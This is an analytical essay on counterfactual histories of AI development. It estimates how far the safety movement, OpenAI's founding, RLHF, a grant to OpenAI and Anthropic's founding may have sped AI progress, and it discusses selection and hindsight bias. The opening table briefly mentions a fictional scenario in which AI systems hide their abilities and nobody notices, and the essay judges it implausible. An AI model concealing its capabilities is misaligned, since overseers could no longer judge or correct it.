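| Yudkowsky never talks to Hassabis, Altman or the philosopher Nick Bostrom | This is the starting point, and a small change |
| The AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell never become worried | No; both had their own reasons for concern |
| DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic do not exist | Partly; Yudkowsky introduced DeepMind's founders to an early investor, but they already wanted to build general AI |
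| Companies buy fewer chips for AI and scale up years later | Probably, if those laboratories are missing |
| Companies do little training on human preferences | Probably at first, though customers would still want reliable chatbots |
| ASML licenses its most advanced chipmaking technology to several companies during the pandemic | No; this is a separate addition |
| AI systems hide their abilities and nobody notices | No; this needs further failures by companies and governments |

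The essay is fairly clear about what changes, but it changes many things at once. Supposing that a few conversations never happened would be a minimal rewrite of history, but supposing that nobody outside science fiction takes general AI seriously goes further, because mathematicians such as Alan Turing and I. J. Good were discussing machines that outthink people by the 1960s.

The chipmaking licence matters most to the ending. In reality, only the Dutch company ASML makes the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the finest patterns on chips, which limits how fast anyone can make more of these chips. In the story, production problems and European regulators lead ASML to license the technology, partly to protect the supply of chips for cars. Factories can then expand quickly when demand arrives. But the car industry's pandemic shortage was mostly of older chips, which don't need these machines.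 A licence also wouldn't have supplied the specialised mirrors and lasers that ASML buys from other firms. If we give the deal a 5% chance, any version of the ending that needs it has at most a 5% chance. A sharp acceleration might still happen without the licence, because hardware would have become cheaper during the delay.

Some of the assumptions are also hard to reconcile. The companies pay for their new data centres with few outsiders noticing, yet chips become so scarce that gamers can't buy them. A shortage that large would show up in Nvidia's sales, and investors would ask who was buying.

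The story allows for reversion in only one direction. Somebody eventually rediscovers that larger models work better, but nobody effectively rediscovers that they might be dangerous. Automated systems cause deaths at a hospital chain and bankrupt a financial firm, and companies respond by adding monitoring tools. Levy finds it ironic that some scholars use counterfactuals to prove that history could easily have gone differently, then describe the alternative as though it could have gone only one way. The essay has this problem because a few conversations before 2015 change everything in its story, while even fatal accidents after that change very little.

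We can test that part against real technologies that no famous people warned could cause extinction. Facial recognition is a reasonable example. In June 2020, after protests over police violence, IBM gave up general-purpose facial recognition, and Amazon and Microsoft stopped selling theirs to American police, at least for a time. Ordinary worries about bias and civil rights were enough to make large companies hold a product back. This is evidence against the essay's assumption that nothing would have slowed companies down without the safety movement, though much less money was at stake.

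The author concedes that the story isn't evidence and offers it as a caution against the opposite story, which is also invented. It works well as a caution because critics who remove the safety movement from history must also remove the research, warnings and trained people it produced. They therefore can't assume that the extra years would have gone into safety work. This objection about cotenability holds even if the essay's world of 2027 is very unlikely.

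### No OpenAI in 2015

A stricter alternative history changes one decision. When Altman and Musk were recruiting in late 2015, Google made Ilya Sutskever a generous offer to stay, and he hesitated before choosing OpenAI. Suppose he accepts Google's offer, some of the other recruits then lose confidence, and Altman and Musk drop the plan that December. Everyone is still free to try again later. Sutskever was already convinced that larger neural networks would work better, and he now argues for them at Google, which has far more computers.

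The result to explain is a chatbot race by the end of 2023, about a year after the real one began. We can define a race as at least two large technology companies reorganising their work to compete over chatbots. The probabilities below are rough judgements, and each is conditional on the earlier events in its row.

| By the end of 2017, have Musk, Altman or their recruits founded a similar laboratory? | By the end of 2021, has anyone given outsiders access to a model as good as GPT-3? | By the end of 2023, is there a chatbot race? | Probability of the whole history |
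|---|---|---|---|
| Yes, 60% | Yes, 60% | Yes, 70% | 25% |
| Yes, 60% | Yes, 60% | No, 30% | 11% |
| Yes, 60% | No, 40% | Yes, 20% | 5% |
| Yes, 60% | No, 40% | No, 80% | 19% |
| No, 40% | Yes, 30% | Yes, 40% | 5% |
| No, 40% | Yes, 30% | No, 60% | 7% |
| No, 40% | No, 70% | Yes, 10% | 3% |
| No, 40% | No, 70% | No, 90% | 25% |

The 60% for a second attempt reflects how badly the founders wanted a rival to Google. In May 2015 Altman wrote to Musk that if AI was going to happen anyway, it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program from Google's DeepMind, beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players, which would have made the founders more worried that Google would get there first. But the best recruits would have taken other jobs, and Musk had two large companies to run.

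The middle column reflects Google's strength in language models. But Google tended to keep its best models private, so an equally good model at Google would not by itself count as a yes. In the last column, a new laboratory is more likely than an established company to start a race because it has less of a reputation to lose.

The four rows that end in a race add up to about 38%, so the chance that the race would still not have begun by the end of 2023 is about 62%. If a second laboratory had been certain, the chance of a race by then would rise to 50%, and if it had been impossible, the chance would fall to 19%. Someone who thinks the value of larger models was obvious might raise the middle probabilities from 60% and 30% to 90% and 70%, which would bring the chance of a race to 51%.

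In one of the two most likely histories in the table, a similar laboratory opens, trains a similar model and starts a race, much as OpenAI did. In the other, none of this happens. Each has a probability of only 25%, so anyone who presented either as what would have happened would probably be wrong, even though each has only three steps.

### Whose beliefs come out

Many historians think counterfactuals reflect only what their writers already believed. E. H. Carr dismissed them as "parlour games". As Levy summarises his complaint, writers choose the turning point arbitrarily, speculate about what follows and reach the conclusion that suits them. Richard Evans, another historian, finds wishful thinking throughout the genre. An admirer of OpenAI could fill in the table above so that Google starts the race at the same time anyway, and a critic could fill it in so that the race starts ten years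 later.

The psychologist Philip Tetlock has evidence that experts behave like this. In *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), he described asking specialists whether the Soviet Union would have become milder much earlier if the Communist Party had removed Stalin in the 1920s. Their answers depended heavily on their politics, with conservatives more doubtful than liberals. He also told specialists about imaginary discoveries in the Soviet archives, and they found more fault with the research when its results went against their views.

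Open-minded experts made a different mistake when Tetlock and Lebow asked them in 2001 about the Cuban missile crisis. Considering many separate ways the crisis could have ended in war made each seem more likely to them, and some gave probabilities that added up to more than 100%. A branching table prevents that error because its last column has to add up to 100%, but its author can still choose convenient numbers.

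Tetlock and Belkin called it "disturbing" that each school of thought could produce its own favourite counterfactuals. Virmajoki, who quotes the passage, is less troubled. He would map the histories that each theory allows and compare them, because no single theory of society is good enough to justify choosing one history. For AI, this would mean comparing a table of possible histories from someone who thinks chips set the pace of progress with one from someone who thinks a few unusual people did.

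Scoblic, Karvetski and Tetlock (2021), in *Did Sino-American Relations Have to Deteriorate?*, tried something similar for American policy on China. They interviewed 15 experts, read many others and sorted their opinions into four schools of thought. They estimated the probability each school would give to each of five possible futures, and how four changes to the past would alter those probabilities. The supposed turning points made surprisingly little difference to the estimates. For the school most worried about China, the estimated probability that China would lash out militarily within ten years fell only from 39% to 32% assuming the United States had pressed Taiwan more consistently to prepare its defences.

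Scoblic and colleagues acknowledge that this method can't establish what would have happened. They called their work a pilot, and they estimated the numbers themselves from what the experts had said and written. But people can use the method to find out that a disagreement matters less than they thought. A critic and a defender of OpenAI could each estimate the chance of an AI catastrophe in the real world and in a world where Sutskever stayed at Google. If each person's two figures are almost the same, they don't really disagree about whether founding OpenAI did much harm.

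The best reply to the sceptics is that historians who make causal claims rely on an alternative history even if they don't write it down. Saying that OpenAI caused the race, for example, assumes that nobody else would have started it at about the same time, and readers can't easily check that assumption unless it is stated. Levy also cites research finding that once people know how something turned out, they tend to think it was always likely, and that considering alternatives partly corrects this. Researchers can test counterfactual forecasts by rerunning history in simulated worlds, and according to Scoblic and colleagues, this work supports the view that the best forecasters give fairly reliable probabilities.

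Real history offers a weaker check. *Predicting the Past* (Gill, Trachtenberg and colleagues, 2025) urges historians to write down what they expect closed archives to contain, with their reasons and level of confidence, before the records open. At least one historian had concluded that Britain's First World War debts to the United States effectively stopped mattering in 1940. Records from both countries later showed that the debts caused diplomatic tension for decades. The paper also proposes tournaments in which historians predict the contents of documents that only the organisers have seen, and suggests that scholars who disagree should settle in advance which findings would support each side.

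We can partly test a history without OpenAI against records of what people planned in the real one. Before looking at those records, whoever built the branching table could predict with 70% confidence that Google had no plan before June 2020 to let outsiders use a language model as capable as GPT-3, and with 60% confidence that Altman and Musk discussed going ahead without Sutskever. If Google's files contained such a plan, the 30% in the table would be too low. If the founders had agreed to open the laboratory even without Sutskever, his staying at Google would not have been enough to prevent OpenAI, and the table would need a different starting point.

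## Estimating the speed-up in months

Several people have guessed how much particular actions sped up AI, mostly in online arguments. Some were replying to Karnofsky's *A Playbook for AI Risk Reduction (focused on misaligned AI)* (2023), and others to Remmelt's *What did AI Safety’s specific funding of AGI R&D labs lead to?* (2023). None of them published a full calculation.

| Who, and when | Action | What came sooner | Speed-up |
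|---|---|---|---|
| Paul Christiano, 2023 or later | His own work on RLHF and language models at OpenAI, 2017–2020 | Powerful AI | A few days |
| Christiano, early 2023 | OpenAI's release of ChatGPT | AGI | 1–4 weeks |
| Oliver Habryka, early 2023 | OpenAI's release of ChatGPT | AGI | 8–16 weeks |
| A critic of Karnofsky, mid-2023 | Anthropic's existence, mainly over the previous nine months | Transformative AI | 3–5 months |
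| Ryan Greenblatt, July 2023 | Work at OpenAI by people who joined out of concern for the long-term future | Advanced AI | 6 months to 3 years |
| A LessWrong commenter, early 2023 | Everything the rationalist community did, including its part in the founding of DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic | AGI | About 5 years |

The rationalist community consists of people around LessWrong and similar forums, many of whom worried about AI early. Transformative AI usually means AI that changes the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did.

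The guesses range from days to years, but only the two for ChatGPT are estimates of the same thing. Greenblatt's estimate covered the work of a group that included Christiano, and the LessWrong commenter's covered that group and more. Someone could therefore consistently believe that Christiano sped AI up by a few days, OpenAI's safety-minded staff by a year and the whole community by five years. The guesses also assume different counterfactuals, from removing one product launch to removing a whole company.

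### A person's share of the work

One method is to guess what share of all progress a person or group contributed over some period, then multiply by the length of the period. Christiano guessed that he had accelerated progress by "a few tenths of a percent" in his four years at OpenAI. If we take that as 0.3%, the speed-up is:

0.003 × 4 × 365 = 4.4 days

With 0.1% it would be a day and a half, and with 0.9% about two weeks.

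Christiano also guessed that he was among the 100 people who did most to speed up AI in those years, but not among the top ten. This fits his guess of 0.3%, since a hundred people contributing that much each would account for 30% of all progress, leaving plenty for the top ten and everyone else. A guess of 3% would not have fit, because a hundred such contributions would total 300%.

The method works best for someone whose work resembled everyone else's. Christiano expects safety research to add little to overall progress because few people do it, they aren't trying to speed AI up, and each extra researcher adds less when many are already at work. He accepts that the details of a particular case could make it an exception. Critics of RLHF think it is one because it removed an obstacle holding back every company's products. If they are right, counting people or hours would badly understate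 its effect.

Small percentages are also hard to judge until someone converts them into time. In the discussion that Remmelt started, Greenblatt, a researcher at the safety organisation Redwood Research, defended Open Philanthropy's grant to OpenAI by arguing that if it made the race 0.001% faster and OpenAI 5% more focused on safety, it was an amazingly good trade. Nick Laing, who had suggested the 0.001% figure, replied that he instinctively saw a 0.1% speed-up as the greater harm, though he was very unsure. Over ten years, 0.001% is less than an hour and 0.1% is less than four days.

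Greenblatt thought the speed-up was probably far more than 0.001%. He guessed that the safety-minded staff caused a speed-up of six months to three years, or 5% to 30% of a decade, and noted that his guess was higher than most people's. But he thought the grant's $30 million had a tiny effect compared with their work, and that most of them would have worked at OpenAI without it. A critic therefore can't attribute the whole six months to three years to the grant.

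### From dollars to weeks

Habryka started with investment, guessing that ChatGPT had added about $10 billion to investment in AI, mostly by setting off a race between Google and Microsoft. Christiano called this unreasonable until he learned that Habryka was counting all company spending on AI in 2023, which Habryka put at $200–500 billion. On that base, $10 billion is an increase of 2–5%, and Christiano was "probably happy to agree".

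He then guessed that an increase of 2–5% would bring AGI forward by one to two weeks, or by less than a week if it lasted only a year. He didn't show how he converted money into time, but a remark by the researcher Carl Shulman, quoted in a note to *A Playbook for AI Risk Reduction (focused on misaligned AI)*, suggests a method. Shulman was discussing effective compute, which is computing power adjusted for algorithmic improvements. It grows at least fourfold a year, so a developer with a sixteenth of the leader's resources can become equally dangerous within one to two years. At exactly fourfold growth, the lag is two years, because 4 × 4 = 16.

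The same reasoning works for small differences:

years gained = ln(1 + increase) / ln(yearly growth factor)

At fourfold growth a year, a 2% increase gains 5 days and a 5% increase gains 13 days, which is close to Christiano's guess. The formula works because raising an exponential curve by a fixed percentage is the same as moving it earlier. It assumes the increase is permanent and everything needed for progress increases together. If companies have more money but can't find more skilled researchers or electricity, they gain less time.

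The result depends heavily on what counts as investment in AI. Another participant thought Habryka's total was inflated. If a large technology company invested $50 billion in a year, paid $300,000 per employee, and spent twice as much on equipment as on salaries, it would need about 55,000 people working on AI. These companies had only 100,000 to 200,000 employees each. The participant guessed that the major companies had invested about $50 billion in total. If that were all the investment in AI, another $10 billion would be a 20% increase, for a speed-up of about seven weeks.

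Changing the $10 billion figure makes less difference. When Habryka read that ChatGPT had reached an estimated 100 million monthly users within two months, he raised his estimate of its impact by 50%. With his original base, that increases the gain from 5–13 days to 8–19 days.

Habryka still reached 8–16 weeks, partly because he thought the new money was three to five times as harmful as ordinary AI investment. He expected more of it to go directly towards AGI. On that view, $10 billion is equivalent to $30–50 billion of ordinary spending, an increase of 6–25%, which the formula converts to two to eight weeks. The rest of his estimate came from a small chance that ChatGPT had changed the race drastically. So the two men agreed on the amount of money but not on its effect. Habryka also worried that more companies would now compete and that regulation would become harder, but an estimate in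 weeks doesn't measure those effects.

### The adding-up check

Christiano had at first objected that Habryka was giving ChatGPT too large a share of the total. Many other things affected how much companies invested in AI, including the existence of OpenAI, decisions at Google, Microsoft's willingness to invest and the surprising success of the Transformer. If each is credited with an enormous effect, the effects add up to far more than the total.

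Habryka answered with a rough calculation, guessing that AI investment varies by about 50% from year to year, or $100–250 billion, and that new products explain about half of that variation, or $50–125 billion. ChatGPT's $10 billion would then be 8–20% of the product-driven variation, which seemed reasonable for the most successful AI product so far.

Christiano then pointed out an error that had counted against Habryka. The quantities that must add up to 100% are shares of variance, and variance is the square of the standard deviation, the usual measure of spread. Suppose that investment has a standard deviation of $100 billion and that 100 independent causes each move it up or down by $10 billion. The variances add up exactly:

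100 × 10² = 100²

The sizes of the effects add up to $1,000 billion, which is ten times the standard deviation because some causes raise investment while others lower it, and they largely cancel out. A $10 billion effect therefore accounts for only 1% of the variance. If the standard deviation is Habryka's $50–125 billion, the effect accounts for 0.6–4%, much less than the 8–20% he was defending.

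Speed-ups in months don't have to add up to a fixed total, since two laboratories' but-for effects can overlap or depend on each other. Adding them up is still a useful check for exaggeration. A critic can list the other causes that mattered at least as much and give each the same figure. Ten causes that each brought AGI forward by 8–16 weeks add up to about one and a half to three years, which is believable, but at five years each they add up to fifty. Someone who claims that one community brought AGI forward by five years therefore has to argue that very few other things mattered as much, or that most of them depended on that community.

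### Evidence on the conversion

There is little data on how much time extra staff, money or computing power saves. The best long-term data on staff comes from the computer chip industry. Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb found in 2020 that chipmakers needed 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s just to keep doubling chip density every two years.

That research effort grew by about 7% a year, so in the formula a permanent 1% increase would equal about eight weeks of growth. When resources grow fourfold each year, the same increase equals less than three days. The faster a field grows, the less time a fixed share of its resources represents, so a speed-up estimated for a small, slow-growing field should not be applied to AI after 2022.

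The record for AI itself is short. Ege Erdil, Tamay Besiroglu and Anson Ho surveyed ways of measuring how research effort turns into progress, but their machine learning data covered only ten years of computer vision and four of reinforcement learning. They warned that all their estimates had serious flaws.

Computing power is easier to check. Epoch AI has estimated that the computing needed to train a language model of a given quality halves about every eight months, so a sixfold reduction should take about 21 months. The Chinese company DeepSeek released its V3 model 21 months after GPT-4. V3 was at least as good as the original GPT-4 on most tests, and its training took roughly a sixth of the computing that Epoch estimates for GPT-4. The match is probably partly luck, because OpenAI has never published GPT-4's figure and V3 was the better model. The comparison also shows only how quickly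 the computing needed for a given quality falls, not whether another $10 billion would have made progress faster.

### Release dates and pass-through

Karnofsky's critic thought that OpenAI had probably released both ChatGPT and GPT-4 earlier because of Anthropic, and therefore guessed that Anthropic had brought transformative AI three to five months closer. As the worked case showed, the evidence that Anthropic sped up ChatGPT's release is weaker than "probably" suggests.

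Karnofsky answered that even if a product came out some months earlier, it was "a big leap" to say that transformative AI would arrive earlier by the same number of months. The critic replied that the pass-through, meaning the share of the product speed-up that carries over to transformative AI, was over 100%, so the months gained on a product were a lower bound on the months gained overall. The critic's reasons were that better AI would help people build still better AI, and that investment, demand for chips and new talent would all arrive sooner. Karnofsky is hardly neutral, since he is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, but readers can check his reasoning.

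He asked what would have happened if OpenAI had held ChatGPT back but still released GPT-4 on its actual date. Research would have continued in the meantime, because the companies already in the field had enough money to work at nearly full speed for a few months without new investors. GPT-4 would have been just as impressive and profitable when it appeared.

How much of the speed-up carried over depends on what limited investment. ChatGPT may have created so much excitement that investment was limited only by how quickly money and people could arrive. In that case, a three-month speed-up at the start would still be about three months at the end. But if investors respond to how capable the best visible systems are, ChatGPT's release date hardly mattered as long as GPT-4's stayed the same. Karnofsky thought the truth was somewhere in between, because revenue mattered a great deal and depends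 on both time and capability. Investors were also reacting to other products, such as the image generator Midjourney.

ChatGPT came out about three and a half months before GPT-4. If pass-through is equally likely to be 100% or zero, the expected speed-up is 1.75 months. If there is a 75% chance that it is zero and a 25% chance that it is 100%, the expected speed-up is less than a month.

Karnofsky and his critic also used different contrasts. The critic thought Anthropic had brought GPT-4 forward as well, while Karnofsky held GPT-4's date fixed. Pass-through should be higher when a model is brought forward than when only its launch is, because researchers can build on a better model as soon as they have it. Launching an existing model earlier mostly changes what outsiders know. It also alerts politicians sooner, which Karnofsky counted as a benefit that partly offsets the lost time, especially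 for people who hope regulation will slow AI down.

Estimates of Anthropic's effect fell as more companies joined the race. Karnofsky said he had been considerably more worried about this kind of acceleration in mid-2022 than after ChatGPT's release. In 2025 a LessWrong contributor who was still angry about Anthropic's founding thought its current research shortened timelines "at least a little", though not by much, mainly by pushing OpenAI to hurry. In July 2025 Karnofsky, by then at Anthropic, told Rob Wiblin that some rivals would be delighted if Anthropic slowed down, because they could more easily win and hire people who want to work at the frontier. He may well be right about 2025, but we can infer little from that about 2021, when Anthropic had far fewer serious rivals.

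### A head start against a hardware floor

The largest guesses at the speed-up concern when serious work on AGI began. In this argument, the rationalist community influenced the founders of the leading laboratories, who believed in AGI when few others did. They made it respectable to spend millions of dollars training a general-purpose model, which would otherwise have looked like chasing science fiction. Their demand then encouraged better chips and algorithms.

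A LessWrong commenter accepted most of this but doubted that the community had brought AGI forward by a decade. The commenter argued that without the laboratories, people would still have bought graphics cards for video games, and chips would have kept improving. As computing became cheaper, more people could have afforded to try a large model, until one of them got a result striking enough to convince investors. Progress would then have been unusually quick because the better chips would already have existed. Even if the community had given AGI research a ten-year head start, the commenter expected a world without the laboratories to reach AGI less than four years after ours.

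The speed-up depends on how much more believers in AGI would spend than anyone else, and on how fast costs fall. Suppose believers were willing to spend ten times as much on an experimental model. Without them, the experiment would have to wait until its cost fell by a factor of ten, which takes 3.3 halvings. According to Epoch AI, the computing power that a dollar buys doubled about every two and a half years between 2006 and 2021.

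| Progress without the believers | Halvings of cost per year | Wait |
|---|---|---|
| Cheaper chips only | 0.4 | 8.3 years |
| Cheaper chips, and better algorithms that halve the computing needed every two years | 0.9 | 3.7 years |
| Cheaper chips, and algorithms that improve as quickly as they really did (a halving every eight months) | 1.9 | 1.7 years |

So with the same chips, the wait could be under two years or over eight, depending on how quickly other people would have improved the algorithms. The commenter thought that most progress had come from trying many things on better hardware, and that several other designs could have worked in place of the Transformer. If progress needed a series of difficult ideas, each building on the one before, cheap chips could not have made up the lost time. The table also assumes that chips improve at the same rate in both worlds, although part of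 the demand for the best chips now comes from AI companies.

Other participants disagreed widely. One put the expected speed-up at about five years. Another had thought people meant ten to forty years, was surprised by the lower figure, and wouldn't have given up LessWrong's work on explaining the danger to avoid a five-year speed-up. A third gave only a 3% chance to a speed-up of more than ten years, reasoning that chips would have become cheap enough for somebody to try within a decade. Another listed researchers they thought would have worked on AI without LessWrong, including Ilya Sutskever, Geoffrey Hinton and Demis Hassabis.

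### Compounding and overhang

An early speed-up can grow or shrink before dangerous systems arrive. Karnofsky's critic expected it to compound, but Karnofsky couldn't see why it would. He argued that the extra investment, hiring and public demonstrations would almost certainly have happened before transformative AI anyway, so if each happens three months sooner, transformative AI arrives only three months sooner.

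His reasoning holds even if AI speeds up AI research. If the pace of progress depends only on how good AI already is, a world that is three months behind passes through the same stages at the same pace and finishes three months late. The gap grows only if the delay causes something else that slows progress further. A company might miss its yearly budget decision and lose twelve months instead of three, or a government might pass a law in the meantime that it would not have passed once the industry had grown powerful.

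A speed-up also grows if early success makes later growth faster than it would ever have been otherwise. If ChatGPT raised the growth of effective compute from 4x to 4.2x a year for three years, the gain would be about five and a half weeks, which is more than the formula gives for a permanent 5% rise in investment.

Acceleration can also shorten the lead that a given advantage in resources provides. At sixteenfold growth, the two-year lag in Shulman's example falls to one year, and he expected it to be shorter close to advanced AGI. There is disagreement about how much growth will accelerate. The philosophers William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse have argued that AI models may surpass the best human researchers within about five years. Sceptics expect shortages of real-world data and of computing power for experiments to hold progress back.

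Christiano expected a speed-up to shrink mainly because of overhang, the unused capacity that lets a delayed technology catch up. Without RLHF, he argued, people would have underestimated language models for longer, and investment would have risen more steeply once they recognized what the models could do. He thought this would cancel most of the benefit of a delay. He also preferred that the first transformative system cost $10 billion to train rather than $1 billion, because spending can scale up much faster from a low level.

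Suppose that effective compute grows fourfold a year in the real world, and that a six-month delay leaves the alternative world with half as much. If companies in the alternative world then increase their effective compute eightfold a year, they catch up within a year. If they manage only fivefold growth, they are still about two months behind after two years. A speed-up in 2022 could therefore have disappeared by 2024 or lasted much longer, depending on how quickly companies could have caught up.

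Companies can catch up quickly only if chips, data centres and trained people are already available. The best AI chips were scarce for much of 2023, which suggests companies had little hardware to spare. If the alarm had come later, chipmakers would have had less reason to expand beforehand, so the scarcity would have come later too. Unused capacity was more plausible in software, because companies such as Google already had models they weren't selling.

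### An estimate for RLHF

For the RLHF claim to hold, the first dangerous system would have to have come at least three months later without the research. We can estimate that delay by multiplying four factors:

speed-up of the dangerous system = speed-up of the chatbot × pass-through × share left after catching up × compounding

Pass-through is the share of the chatbot's speed-up that carried over to research and investment soon afterwards. The next factor is how much of that carried-over speed-up remained when the dangerous system arrived. The ranges below are rough judgements, each with a 90% chance of containing the true value. The chatbot's range reflects the earlier conclusion that OpenAI would probably have found a way to do without RLHF within months, though a long delay was possible.

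| Factor | Low | Middle | High | Result if only this factor changes | Share of the uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed-up of the chatbot | 1 month | 4 months | 16 months | 0.2 to 3.5 months | 58% |
| Pass-through | 10% | 30% | 90% | 0.3 to 2.6 months | 36% |
| Share left after catching up | 40% | 60% | 90% | 0.6 to 1.3 months | 5% |
| Compounding | × 1 | × 1.2 | × 1.44 | 0.7 to 1.0 months | 1% |

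The middle values give 4 × 0.3 × 0.6 × 1.2 = 0.86 months, or about 26 days. Taking every low value gives about one day, and taking every high value gives nearly 19 months, but the four factors are unlikely to all be extreme in the same direction. If they are independent and each follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the 90% range is from four days to a little over five months. The mean is 1.6 months, higher than the middle estimate because there is a small chance of a much longer speed-up. The chance of reaching the three-month threshold is about 13%.

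The last column uses Christiano's rule that shares of variance add up to 100%, applied to logarithms because the factors multiply. Nearly all the uncertainty comes from the first two factors. If we learned that the chatbot's speed-up was exactly four months, the result's range would narrow to between eight days and just under three months. Learning the exact amount of compounding would barely change it. So OpenAI's tests of chatbots without RLHF would be more useful for judging this claim than another argument about self-improving AI.

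Someone who agrees with Karnofsky's critic will think the range for compounding is too narrow. Widening it to a multiplier of one to five raises the middle estimate of the speed-up to 1.6 months and the chance of reaching the threshold to about 30%.

The factors are probably not independent either. A longer chatbot delay would have let more unused capacity build up, so companies could have caught up faster afterwards. If 40% of a 16-month delay remained after catching up, instead of 60%, the dangerous system's speed-up would be 2.3 months instead of 3.5. With the other two factors at their middle values, even the longest delay in the table would then fall short of the threshold.

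## Why the backfire stories people tell are not a fair sample

RLHF, the OpenAI grant and the founding of Anthropic are worth investigating because critics say they backfired. Since they were picked for that reason rather than at random, we can learn very little from them about how often well-meant decisions backfire. Any distortion that results from picking cases this way is a selection effect.

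Four things usually determine whether a decision becomes a story. Something large has to happen afterwards, whether or not the decision caused it. It helps if the people involved are famous, and if the result is what they wanted to prevent. Enough records also have to survive for somebody to tell the story in detail, and lawsuits release only some of those records.

The grant to OpenAI passes all four. The same funder, Open Philanthropy, also lists a $1,134,769 grant to support *Asterisk*, a quarterly journal, and hardly anyone asks whether that money brought dangerous AI closer. It very likely didn't, but an estimate of how often grants backfire has to include it. Some real backfires also go unnoticed. If a fellowship for safety research trained someone who then spent ten years making models more capable at a large company, perhaps nobody would ever connect that work to the fellowship.

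### Twenty-one stories from 200 decisions

Suppose people worried about AI make 200 decisions and 10% of them backfire. Other people later retell 60% of the backfires and 5% of the rest.

| | Decisions | Share retold | Stories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backfired | 20 | 60% | 12 |
| Did not backfire | 180 | 5% | 9 |
| Total | 200 | | 21 |

Of the 21 stories, 12 (57%) are about real backfires. Someone who took the stories for a fair sample would think that more than half of all such decisions backfire, when the true figure is one in ten. If people also tell the other nine as backfires because something bad happened afterwards, a listener who believes every story will be wrong about 43% of them.

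A modest bias at each of the four filters can produce retelling rates as different as 60% and 5%. If a backfire has an 88% chance of passing each filter and any other decision has a 47% chance, their chances of passing all four are about 60% and 5% (0.88⁴ and 0.47⁴).

We could correct for this if we knew how often each kind of outcome gets retold. Backfires are 12 times as likely to become stories, so dividing the stories' 12-to-9 odds by 12 gives the true odds of 1 to 9. But nobody knows the real retelling rates. If backfires were only 4 times as likely to become stories, the same 21 stories would imply that 25% of decisions backfire. If backfires were 30 times as likely, the stories would imply about 4%.

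Success stories mislead in the same way. If people retell 5% of the backfires and 60% of the rest, we hear 109 stories, and only one of them is about a backfire. Funders and laboratories have reason to publicise what went well. The *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) from Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, reports that the organisation directed over $1 billion in 2025, the most in its history. The grants that a funder chooses to describe in an annual letter are not a random sample. Someone who mostly reads such letters and someone who mostly reads critics' forums could each know dozens of true stories and still disagree sharply about how often grants do harm.

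### Choosing cases by their outcome

Political scientists call this "selection on the dependent variable", which means choosing cases because they had the outcome one wants to explain. Geddes (1990), in *How the Cases You Choose Affect the Answers You Get*, showed how it had affected the conclusions of several respected studies.

To explain why a few poor countries had grown rich so quickly, one group of scholars studied Taiwan, South Korea, Singapore, Brazil and Mexico. They noticed that all five governments had kept unions weak and concluded that repressing labour helps an economy grow. Geddes scored developing countries from 1 to 4 on how harshly they treated unions and compared the scores with their growth from 1960 to 1982. Among East Asian countries, repression accounted for 56% of the variation in growth. When she included developing countries from the rest of the world, it accounted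 for 7%, and the more repressive countries grew slightly more slowly. The earlier scholars had left out the many countries that repressed labour and stayed poor.

The East Asian result shows that a sample can favor successes even when researchers did not choose cases for their success. Specialists on the region had not picked countries for their growth, but East Asian economies grew by an average of 5.2% a year, compared with 1.0% in Africa, so choosing the region amounted to choosing fast growers. Someone who studies "safety-minded AI companies" by starting from the best-known laboratories in San Francisco does much the same. DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic all had founders who worried about AI, and all three reached the frontier. To find out whether that worry contributed to their success, we would also need to study companies with equally worried founders that never reached the frontier,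 and companies such as Meta that reached it without such founders.

Geddes also tested part of Theda Skocpol's theory of revolutions, the claim that foreign military threats set off the crises that lead to revolutions. Skocpol had mainly studied France, Russia and China, which all had revolutions. Geddes looked at Latin American countries with the kinds of villages and landowners that the theory requires, and counted defeats in which a country was invaded or lost territory. Only one of the eight defeats, Bolivia's, was followed by a revolution within 20 years. Mexico and Nicaragua had revolutions without a recent defeat.

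She did not claim to have refuted either theory. Her comparison of unions and growth left out other causes, and she had not chosen the Latin American countries at random. She also thought studies of striking cases were ideal for working out how something happens and suggesting causes, as long as nobody treated them as tests.

Selection bias matters even to an investigator who cares only about OpenAI. *Insights and Pitfalls*, an article by David Collier and James Mahoney, considers why qualitative researchers should worry about it even if they don't want to generalise. One reason is that we judge a single case partly by what we believe about others. If we think that giving a laboratory money usually speeds it up, we need less evidence to believe that giving OpenAI money sped it up in 2017, and we may have formed that belief from the same few famous laboratories.

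### Knowing how it turned out

Hindsight bias is the tendency, once we know an outcome, to overestimate how predictable it was. The classic experiments are in Fischhoff's *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (1975). He gave Israeli students a short account of a war that began in 1814 between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal, and asked how likely each of four outcomes had been. Students who were not told the result gave a British victory a 34% chance on average, while those told that the British had won gave it 57%. Students falsely told that the Gurkhas had won gave a Gurkha victory a 38% chance, compared with 21% among those not told the result.

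In all 24 comparisons across four such stories, students gave an outcome a higher probability if they believed it had happened. The average rise was 10.8 percentage points, which roughly doubled the odds. The effect was larger for outcomes that had seemed unlikely beforehand, as backfires usually do.

Students' beliefs about who had won also affected which facts they thought mattered. Those who believed the British had won gave much more weight to a sentence about British officers learning caution after sharp reverses than those who believed the Gurkhas had. Similarly, the 2017 backflip experiment now looks like an obvious step towards ChatGPT, though few people thought so then. In later experiments, Fischhoff asked students to answer as they would have without knowing the result, or to guess how other students had answered. They overestimated what they and the others would have known.

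Attempts to repeat these experiments have had mixed results. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in a replication database, lists one success and two failures. The success, by Chen and colleagues in 2021, had 890 participants and found a fairly large effect of 0.60 standard deviations. Seda and colleagues' *Hindsight Bias* (2025) tested 431 people in Brazil and found no significant difference, with a pooled effect of only 0.12. An older analysis, Christensen-Szalanski and Willham's *The hindsight bias* (1991), combined 122 studies and found a small overall correlation of 0.17, equivalent to an effect of roughly 0.35. So the bias is probably real, but weaker and less dependable than the 1975 results suggest.

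Hindsight can favour either side in the argument over AI. If it makes a chatbot race look predictable, the people who developed RLHF seem more to blame for not predicting it. But it also makes the race seem more inevitable, which supports their defence that someone else would have started it. An investigator who discounts one impression because of hindsight should discount the other too.

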